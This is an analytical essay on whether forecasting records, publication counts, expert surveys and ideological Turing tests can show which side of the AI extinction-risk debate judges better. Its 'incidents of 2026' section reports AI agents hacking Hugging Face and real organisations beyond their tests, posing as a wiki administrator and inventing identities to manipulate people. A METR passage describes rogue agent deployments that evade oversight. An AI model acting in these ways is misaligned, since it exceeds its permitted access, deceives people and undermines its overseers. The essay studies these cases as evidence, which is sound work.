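In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore all these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, or by working it out from a well-tested model, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts. They argue that extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no such model, so a forecaster can only guess, and the only reason they can give for trusting the guess is that their earlier guesses were good.

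Narayanan and Kapoor don't think that being right about AI capabilities carries over to judging AI danger. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to expect aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting further milestones, but they deny that anyone has shown skill at estimating the chance of extinction.

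Narayanan and Kapoor also object that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating tiny risks. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event, and G does too but never says less than 1%. G might call a one-in-a-million risk 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if events of every probability are equally common, F would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of outscoring G on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

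That conclusion is too strong. Their figures assume that F and G forecast different events, so luck affects each separately. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and the number of questions needed falls to roughly 100,000. If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand are enough. Someone who gives a 1% chance to events that really have a one-in-a-million chance would start to look wrong after 300 of them, because if each did have a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened. An organiser could run such a test to find out whether the concerned inflate small risks in general, but it wouldn't show whether they inflate the risk from AI.

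Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works just as well against very low estimates. A sceptic who puts the chance of powerful AI at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% is claiming that powerful AI would have only about a 1 in 750 chance of causing catastrophe, and no track record supports that claim either. A reader commented on their essay that if the forecasts are worthless, nobody can be confident in its claim that restricting AI is unnecessary.

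Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a note. They argue that people who want the state to restrict others' freedom must justify the probabilities they rely on, and that in this debate those are the people with high estimates. That may be a sound principle of government, but it doesn't show which camp has better judgment. They also say that anyone who trusts the XPT should prefer the superforecasters' figures, because trained generalists have beaten domain experts in past research. Their own example of the aliens counts against this, since that research concerned subjects such as geopolitics. On the XPT's resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were nearly equally accurate.

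The general evidence on long-range forecasting doesn't settle much. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people with short-range skill also do well over long periods. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a study by Philip Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than over two years. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare XPT participants' accuracy for 2024, 2030 and 2050. This would directly measure the correlation between short-range and long-range accuracy, but the 2050 results are about 25 years away.

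### Predictions about misbehaviour

Forecasts of how AI systems will misbehave are more relevant to the dispute than forecasts of benchmark scores, because they are about the second factor. Many of the concerned believe in instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. Some sceptics in the 2023 project thought this fanciful. One wrote that language models are "models of language, not digital hyperhumanoid Machiavellis".

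The table gives each group's median forecast, made in spring 2023, for events by 2030, and the likelihood ratio in favour of the concerned if each event happens. The first two rows are about capabilities and the rest are about misbehaviour.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% | 0.9 |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
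| AI shows it can keep up a deception of human experts | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| Researchers publish four peer-reviewed cases of instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% | 4.6 |
| A developer tries to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 25% | 1% | 25 |

The sceptics expected at least as much progress as the concerned did on coding and mathematics, but not on every capability. For example, the concerned gave AI a 20% chance of passing a demanding robotics test, while the sceptics gave it 5%. The two camps differed most on the questions about misbehaviour, so those questions could distinguish them far better than most of the XPT's did.

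The forecasts are rough. Most took about ten minutes, and when the institute asked a quick version of the question in the last row, the concerned group's median was 40%. Independence is also a problem. One concerned participant complained that the answers on instrumental convergence depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was "essentially meaningless".

### The incidents of 2026

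Three years later, these forecasts could be checked against events. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, had taken part. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. METR's president discussed the OpenAI case and wider industry patterns before a Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

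*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes two more cases. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks, and posed as one of its administrators. In security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people.

Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it attributes human motives to software and obscures what went wrong. A sceptic can add that the agents at OpenAI were hacking because someone had set them a hacking test, and that METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. On this reading, the companies built poor barriers around programs that were pursuing their assigned tasks. A concerned person can answer that this is what instrumental convergence predicts. People in that camp said that an AI system would take resources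 and get round restrictions because doing so helps with almost any task, and none of them said it would need to hate anyone.

The wording of the 2023 questions is useful here because the participants fixed it before they knew what would happen. The question about disabling a system lists autonomous hacking among the behaviours that count as seeking power. OpenAI's case arguably counts as autonomous hacking, unless an attack that grows out of a hacking test isn't autonomous. But the question also requires that the developer try to disable or destroy the system. OpenAI contained the agents, and stopping running agents is not clearly the same as disabling the model behind them. The false identities are evidence of deception, though it is debatable whether the deception was sustained or fooled experts.

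If both questions resolve to yes, the concerned will deserve some credit. The two events are linked, like the AI results in the XPT, so we can't multiply the ratios of 3 and 6. A combined ratio of around 6 would make an undecided onlooker about 86% confident that the concerned had the better understanding of how AI systems behave. The concerned also gave a 17% chance, and the sceptics a 3% chance, of an AI system causing more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. None of these incidents, as reported, approaches that scale. Cheating on a test is still far from ending civilisation, so a sceptic who was wrong about whether AI agents would cheat may be right about whether they will end civilisation.

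### Has the best crux resolved?

The question about the three dangerous abilities is still open. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closest to answering it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR did not think the agents could have hidden a deployment of significant scale if the company had actively investigated.

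That falls short of the crux, which requires METR to find that AI models can avoid being shut down "in the wild". But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

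Both camps accepted this crux in advance, but they may not both accept how it is resolved. METR depends on the companies' goodwill. It let them leave the 2026 exercise without an announcement, and it admits that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. If another group of evaluators reports first, a panel from Open Philanthropy or a similar organisation decides whether that group counts, and sceptics may not regard Open Philanthropy as neutral.

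Finding the three abilities would be much stronger evidence than not finding them. If evaluators find them by the end of 2030, the ratio of 25 would bring an undecided onlooker to 96% confidence in the concerned group's grasp of this subject. If they don't, the ratio is 0.99/0.75, or about 1.3, which would bring the onlooker to 57% confidence in the sceptics' grasp of it.

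## Do publications and professional standing separate the camps?

Many of the forecasts that could tell the camps apart won't resolve until 2030, but anyone can count a researcher's papers, citations and prizes today. The first question is whether either camp has more of them, and the second is whether they make someone a better judge of AI risk.

### What published researchers think

The longest series of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks people who have recently published at leading conferences and journals how likely advanced AI is to have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the median answer in 2016 was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler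 and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
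| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 18% | 51% |

The last row comes from a different question, which asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. AI Impacts also put three versions of that question to random subsets of respondents in 2023, and between 41% and 51% answered 10% or more, depending on the version. Pooling the three versions gives about 47% for 2023, so the rise to 51% in 2024 was small. People tend to give round numbers, so the median doubled from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more passed half.

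The spread of answers matters more here than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%. About a quarter of these researchers therefore put the chance of AI causing disaster at 1% or less, which is at or near the sceptics' view, and another quarter put it at 25% or more, although all of them have published in the same few places. Hanania says a layperson can usually defer to a consensus of experts, but the experts have no consensus on this question.

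Publishing at a top venue clearly doesn't place someone in either camp, though the more eminent researchers might still lean one way. On the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report only that seniority had "little effect" on how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. With 2,704 answers to that question, the survey would probably have detected a modest effect. If half the respondents were senior and half junior, the test described earlier would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.11 standard deviations between the two groups. If seniority is indeed unrelated to worry, the worried camp has no larger share of senior people than the other.

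Seniority is only a stand-in for citations, and the one survey that singled out heavily cited people is much older. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote separately to the 100 most-cited AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. Only 29 replied. On average they gave an 8% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, compared with 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. This suggests that in 2013 the most-cited researchers were less worried than the conference attendees. It is weak evidence about today, because much of the AI work that now earns citations had not been done, and because the attendees had chosen to spend their time on this subject.

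### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Public debate relies on a much smaller sample, the three researchers who shared the Turing Award for deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but LeCun rejects such fears. People worried about AI risk sometimes say that the field's founders side with them two to one.

If people belong to one of two camps, at least two of any three will be in the same camp, so a two-to-one majority is unsurprising. If we treat these three as a random sample of equally decorated researchers, finding two of them concerned is compatible with a true share of concerned researchers anywhere from 9% to 99%. They also aren't a random sample, because they worked closely together for years.

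Even if a survey of every highly decorated researcher found twice as many concerned people as sceptics, the two camps could still be nearly level on average. If standing follows a bell curve and the camps are the same size, a camp whose average is only 0.2 standard deviations higher will have about twice as many members who are more than 3.5 standard deviations above the other camp's average. A gap that small means almost no difference in competence, as the earlier example with 0.18 showed.

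Adding more names doesn't help if someone has picked them. In September 2026 several well-known researchers backed a former Anthropic employee's warning about extinction. Paul Christiano, for example, said that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). The nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Palisade admits that safety teams are over-represented and that it found the interviewees through its own contacts (SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, in Czech), so a sceptic with different contacts could have interviewed twelve people who think extinction very unlikely.

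### The comparison with climate science

In the dispute over climate change, William Anderegg and colleagues did find a large gap in standing (*Expert credibility in climate change*, 2010). They listed 1,372 climate researchers who had written scientific assessments or signed public statements. They classed 903 as convinced that humans are mainly responsible for recent warming and 472 as unconvinced, with three people in both groups. They then used Google Scholar to count each person's climate publications and the citations of their four most-cited papers.

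About 80% of the unconvinced had fewer than 20 climate publications, compared with under 10% of the convinced. Anderegg and colleagues excluded everyone with fewer than 20, which left 817 convinced researchers and 93 unconvinced. The convinced still averaged 119 climate publications, against 60 for the unconvinced, and their top papers averaged 172 citations, against 105. Among the 200 researchers with the most climate publications, only 2.5% were unconvinced.

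Their test statistic for publications can be turned into a gap of the kind used here. The statistic counts the pairs, one researcher from each group, in which the convinced one has published more:

57,020 / (817 × 93) ≈ 0.75

A randomly chosen convinced researcher had published more than a randomly chosen unconvinced one about 75% of the time, which corresponds to d ≈ 0.95 if we assume a bell curve. The same calculation for citations gives about 0.6. Both are several times the 0.18 difference between the best and worst groups in the XPT.

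Critics attacked the study at once. The climate scientist Judith Curry called it completely unconvincing, and John Christy, a prominent sceptic, complained of a blacklist. The critics' more serious objection was that sceptics find it harder to get papers past reviewers who disagree with them, so a low count would partly result from holding the minority view. Anderegg and colleagues acknowledged that groups of like-minded scientists might cite one another and that the extent of this was hard to measure.

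The way they built the list probably widened the gap too, because governments and scientific bodies choose people to write climate assessments partly for their publications, while almost anyone can sign a petition. One of the study's most striking comparisons is also unfair. The 50 most-published convinced researchers averaged 408 climate publications and the 50 most-published unconvinced ones averaged 89, but those are the top 6% of one group and the top 54% of the other. These faults make the exact size of the gap doubtful, but they would have to be very large to remove it, because so few of the most active researchers were unconvinced.

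No comparable study of AI risk seems to exist, and copying Anderegg's method would be difficult. AI Impacts promises its respondents anonymity, so nobody can look up their publications by name. A researcher could start with the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, but sceptics have no equally prominent statement that the risk is negligible, so the researcher would have to find them some other way. The limited evidence suggests that the gap is small. A gap as large as the one in climate science would probably have produced a clear relation between seniority and worry in the 2023 survey.

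### Does publishing go with accurate forecasting?

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known evidence on whether expert standing is correlated with good judgment about the future. Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each outcome a probability.

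The experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving all three outcomes equal chances, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Specialists were no more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields who followed the news. Doctorates and years of experience made hardly any difference, and the experts whom the media consulted most tended to do worse. Yet all of them clearly beat a group of undergraduates who had read short briefings. Knowledge therefore improved forecasts only up to the level of a well-informed reader.

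If the same is true of AI, the validity of publication counts among experts might be about 0.05. Even a gap as large as the one in climate science would then mean an expected difference in competence of 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and a random member of the more published camp would be a better judge than a random member of the other camp about 51% of the time. However, Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections and wars, and predicting when a technical milestone will be reached is much closer to an AI researcher's daily work.

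The AI Impacts surveys contain many such dates. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to match the best poker players by about 2020, and a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019. They expected a machine to write a good high-school history essay by 2026, and chatbots were doing so by 2023. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by 2022, but none did. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, by about 2050. In 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with a best human score of 90.

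The researchers' forecasts were close for a game, too optimistic for a robot and off by about 25 years for mathematics. These are some of the clearer cases from a longer list, so they don't measure overall accuracy. But they suggest that people who work in the field can still misjudge which parts of it will move quickly.

Forecasts for general human-level AI have also moved a good deal. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio, the year by which the researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 one. But when Zhang and colleagues resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents in 2019, their combined forecast had moved later, from 2062 to 2076 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Since human-level AI hasn't arrived, nobody can say which of these dates is closest.

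However, we can already see that some of the answers contradict each other. In 2024 the researchers expected AI to be capable of every *task* by 2042 but of every *occupation* only by 2098, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. In 2023 those who named the year in which human-level AI would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues themselves take such effects as a sign that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the whole range of questions.

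Expertise still doesn't seem to produce distinctive short-run forecasts. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, which are too close for the outcome to do much to distinguish the groups.

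All these records describe researchers as a whole rather than either side of the dispute. AI Impacts has released anonymised data from its 2023 survey, in which the same people estimated the risk and each predicted when AI would be able to do up to four of 39 tasks. Once more of these predictions can be scored, someone could compare the accuracy of the most and least worried respondents. With about 250 estimates per task, that would be a far better test of the two camps than counting the famous names on each side.

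Publications are probably a more valid marker of competence in climate science than in the AI risk dispute. Someone who publishes on climate is usually studying the thing in dispute, by measuring temperatures or testing models of the atmosphere against them. Most machine learning papers are about making systems work better, and a researcher can write many of them without examining whether such systems could escape human control. A long publication list is good evidence that a researcher understands neural networks, but the institute's sceptics and concerned participants disagreed mainly about danger.

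### Whose publications count?

Both camps would get the same total from the same set of papers, but someone first has to choose the set. For its survey, AI Impacts invites people from six venues, all devoted to AI and machine learning in general. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objects in *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list leaves out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Someone worried about AI risk could equally object that it leaves out online forums and company reports, where much AI safety work appears.

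Each choice is likely to change the answer. In the XPT, general specialists in existential risk gave a median of 4.75% for extinction caused by AI, while AI experts gave 3%. Someone who thinks the risk is real will count specialists in existential risk as experts, but someone who thinks it imaginary may deny that the field has any real experts. Both would be breaking Independence. The general AI venues are the fairest choice available, since both camps publish there and the venues were not set up to study catastrophe.

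The wording of questions also affects survey results. O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and according to Portfolio only 3% named existential risk as the main one. This is consistent with AI Impacts' figures, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

In 2023, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take AI Impacts' survey after reading the questions, which he thinks are slanted. He told Scientific American that many of them take the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some tell people to assume that human-level AI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The question about extremely bad outcomes does include that assumption, but the questions about extinction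 and disempowerment ask only what future advances in AI will cause, and they drew similar answers.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out anything like a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to back up their numbers. This is hard to dispute, since Grace grants in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the answers are rough guesses. She defends collecting them because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys show that this is false. The guesses don't need to be accurate for that purpose, but they would need to be if one camp wanted to cite them as the experts' verdict.

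Another problem is that respondents select themselves, as Dietterich's refusal shows. Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey did not reply. If researchers who give disaster a chance of 10% or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, they would make up about 34% of those invited, compared with 51% of those who answered. That is still a large minority, but the median would fall below 10%.

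Grace gives several reasons to think the bias is smaller than that. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI are unlikely to have taken part to spread alarm, yet they gave the same 5% median as everyone else. But respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, a pattern that also appears in the 2025 survey of experts' familiarity with AI safety.

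Mitchell suspects that the surveys attract junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard. She ignored her own invitation, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do more work. If she is right, the effect on the results was probably small, because junior and senior respondents gave similar answers, unless the senior people who ignored the email hold different views from those who answered it.

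Open Philanthropy helped to fund the 2023 survey, and some researchers told Scientific American that such links may have influenced the questions. Grace answers that much of the money raised went to paying respondents, so that more people unconcerned about AI risk would take part, and that she has herself written at length against the case for extinction. The questions are public, so sceptics can check for bias by putting their own versions to a similar sample.

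Paper counts increasingly leave out the people who work with the most capable systems, whichever camp they belong to. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which in recent years have published less and less at the venues it draws on.

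## Can each side state the other's view, and does that show good judgment?

The last of the four candidate markers is the ideological Turing test, which asks people to explain why others disagree with them. A researcher can publish for decades without having to do this. The test is named after Alan Turing's test for computers, which a computer passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it can't tell it from a human. In the ideological version, a person passes if judges who hold a view can't tell that the person rejects it.

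The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in a post on Econlib (2011), in reply to Paul Krugman. Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan doubted this, but he liked that anyone could check it. He offered to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and Caplan would bet on fooling more voters than Krugman did.

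Both camps in the AI dispute could accept such a test because each would judge only how well its opponents had stated its view, and nobody would have to decide which view is true. Caplan also called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom", but it is much harder to establish that the test measures those qualities.

### How to run the test on AI risk

Nobody seems to have published an ideological Turing test on AI risk, though one would not be hard to design. Organisers could recruit machine learning researchers from both camps and ask each to write two essays, one defending their own position and one defending the other camp's. Judges from each camp would then read anonymous essays defending their own camp's position and say which they think were written by people who hold it.

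The writers on the two sides would have to be comparable. Caplan credits Don Boudreaux with the point that intellectuals should be compared with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, and adds that they should also work in the same field. If AI safety researchers outperformed television pundits, we would learn little about the two sides.

The organisers would also need to measure how often judges accept genuine essays, because judges will reject some of them. In the made-up results below, the concerned fool more judges than the sceptics do, but each side's imitations score 15 points below the genuine essays they imitate, so the two sides have done equally well.

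| Position defended | Genuine essays accepted | Fakes accepted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 75% | 60% (by concerned writers) | 15 points |
| Concerned | 65% | 50% (by sceptical writers) | 15 points |

If one judge reads each essay, a study needs more than 300 essays of each of the four kinds to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the two shortfalls.

The results also depend on whom the writers think they are imitating. A reader commenting on another Econlib post, about a 1972 forerunner of the test with hawks and doves, pointed out that an impostor may accurately describe a somewhat different group from the one the judges belong to. This could easily happen with AI. LeCun doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, while most of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project expected powerful AI this century.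 Those sceptics would probably judge a flawless imitation of LeCun to be fake. The instructions should therefore spell out the position, for example that powerful AI is likely this century but very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.

### Tests on other subjects

Researchers have run versions of the test on other disputes. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people, a hundred on each side of the arguments over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person gave three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with these reasons from 1 to 7, without knowing which side the writer was on.

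Brand and colleagues used two standards to decide whether a faked reason passed. It met the absolute standard if someone who really held the position marked it "agree" or "strongly agree". It met the relative standard if that person's rating was at least as high as the average for genuine reasons, rounded to a whole point.

| Writers | Passed, relative | Passed, absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Vegans imitating non-vegans | 71% | 32% |
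| Non-vegans imitating vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents imitating supporters | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters imitating opponents | 54% | 49% |
| Leavers imitating Remainers | 64% | 46% |
| Remainers imitating Leavers | 66% | 44% |

The two sides of each dispute did almost equally well by the relative standard. Vegans look far worse at imitation than non-vegans by the absolute standard, but this is because non-vegans gave even genuine reasons for not being vegan an average rating of only 4.5, while vegans gave genuine reasons for veganism an average of 6.

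This test was easier to pass than Caplan's. The raters said how far they agreed with a reason and were not asked to spot a fake. Brand and colleagues also removed sarcasm and insults before the raters saw anything. One writer, asked to speak for vaccine opponents, described "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic. The insult would have given the writer away at once, but the raters saw only a first-person statement about becoming magnetic.

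Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes an experiment closer to the original idea. The newsletter's author and two colleagues had 902 American Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". The researchers assigned the opening at random, so about half the writers had to lie, and offered a bonus to anyone who convinced most readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned up to $4 for telling the real ones from the fakes.

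The readers did no better than chance, even with statements presented as coming from their own party. Strong partisans faked as well as moderates, and having friends in the other party made little or no difference. The writers also could not predict how well their own statements would do. But a statistical model trained on the texts could tell the fakes from the real statements about 70% of the time.

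When nearly everyone can pass, the test can't show who understands the other side better. A reader of Experimental History objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that writing a paragraph is not much harder. Turing's test and Caplan's chat room let the judges ask questions. On AI risk, a judge could ask someone claiming to be a sceptic which discovery would most raise their estimate of the risk, and someone who had only memorised the usual arguments might struggle to answer.

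Mike Yeomans found a less flattering result in *The straw man effect* (2022). Supporters and opponents of ObamaCare, the American health insurance reform, described the most common arguments on both sides, and according to Experimental History they imitated their opponents poorly. Experimental History suggests that the difference may be due to the subject, or to people listing arguments instead of writing a whole statement. The format can't be the full explanation, because Brand's writers also only listed reasons, and they did well. The difference may also be due to Yeomans comparing the texts with language-processing software, which can detect differences that human readers miss.

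### Did the 2023 groups understand each other?

The nearest thing to a test on AI risk came at the end of the institute's 2023 project. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the two groups still disagreed because they had misunderstood each other. During the project, they had participants summarise each other's views in video calls. A survey afterwards asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side.

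Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the answers by theme and compared each group's arguments with the other group's account of them. The concerned group said the sceptics would argue that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled other dangerous technologies. The sceptics had made all four points themselves. In describing the concerned group's view, the sceptics listed rapid progress, the difficulty of aligning AI, instrumental convergence, incentives to be careless, and the fact that past frequencies are no guide to unprecedented events. The concerned group had also given all five arguments.

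In one of the livelier imitations, a sceptic with the alias Blake wrote as an exasperated member of the concerned group and complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence. A judge from the concerned group might well have taken Blake for an ally.

The sceptics did slightly better by a count of the headings, covering five of the concerned group's six points, while the concerned group covered four of the sceptics' six. One of the two points the concerned group missed was that 2100 is too soon to expect AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, which matters because timing was one of the groups' main disagreements. But the gap is only one heading, and the headings depend on how the researchers grouped a few dozen short answers. The sceptics had also put far more hours into the project.

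Rosenberg and colleagues knew who had written each summary when they judged the two sets similar, and they used no blind judges. They also had no baseline, such as how closely two sceptics would match each other. The participants were likely to do well, because Rosenberg and colleagues had chosen the sceptics partly for the quality of their written reasoning and the concerned for their ability to explain their views clearly.

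The participants were less sure that they had been understood. The survey didn't ask about this directly, but some complained in their comments that the other group was misreading their arguments or had its facts wrong. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than the ability to summarise, and that it may take longer to achieve.

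Even with these weaknesses, the survey suggests that ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the disagreement. Both groups could list most of the opposing arguments, and their estimates were still far apart.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The XPT tested a narrower skill that is easier to score. Participants predicted each other's forecasts, and how well they did this is called their intersubjective accuracy. Paying people for this accuracy is called reciprocal scoring, and it suits questions that nobody can settle for decades. Forecasters who expect the others to be careful and well informed have a reason to study the evidence, because the others' answers will probably follow it. Some evidence suggests that people with high intersubjective accuracy also make accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for long-range ones.

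The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who predicted others' forecasts more accurately (those with higher "intersubjective accuracy") gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. A sceptic could conclude that people concerned about AI risk are worse at understanding other people's views.

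The same results could appear if both camps were equally good at it. People asked to guess what others think tend to guess something close to their own opinion. Imagine that everyone does this to the same degree, by guessing halfway between their own estimate and the true median, which is 1%. For probabilities this small, it makes sense to measure halfway in ratios, using the geometric mean:

guess = √(own estimate × median)

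Suppose the correct answer is 1%, and two people each guess the geometric mean of that answer and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 20% will guess √(20 × 1) ≈ 4.5%, which is 3.5 percentage points too high. Someone whose own estimate is 0.4% will guess √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.6%, which is about 0.4 points too low. If the organisers score guesses by squared error, the first person's penalty is about 90 times the second's, although both have the same habit.

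Part of the difference arises because the first person's opinion is further from the median, at twenty times the median, while the second person's is two and a half times below it. Scoring in percentage points widens the difference because it shrinks errors on the low side. Someone at 0.05% is also a factor of twenty from the median and would guess 0.22%, which is only 0.8 points off, so their penalty would be about a twentieth of the penalty for the person at 20%.

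Scoring the guesses on a logarithmic scale would treat the people at 20% and 0.05% equally, but it would still penalise anyone whose views are unusual. A fairer measure is how far people let their own opinion pull their guess away from the true median, as a share of the whole distance:

w = ln(guess / median) / ln(own estimate / median)

w is 0 for a person who guesses the median correctly and 1 for a person who assumes that everyone agrees with them. Everyone in the example has a w of 0.5. If the concerned had a higher average w than the sceptics, that would be evidence that they understand other people's views less well, but neither of the XPT findings shows this. It would also help to know whether the firmest sceptics underestimated other people's forecasts by as large a factor as the firmest believers overestimated them.

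The finding that good predictors gave lower estimates for every kind of risk adds less evidence than it seems to. The institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, so if good predictors gave low estimates for one, we should expect them to give low estimates for the others.

Intersubjective accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how well someone understands other people's reasons. A participant can learn from a team's discussions that most people say about 1% without knowing why. Another may understand their reasons perfectly but wrongly expect them to have changed their minds by the end.

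### Do the sceptics know the literature?

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the usual evidence that sceptics haven't studied the case they reject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. They rated how familiar they were with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

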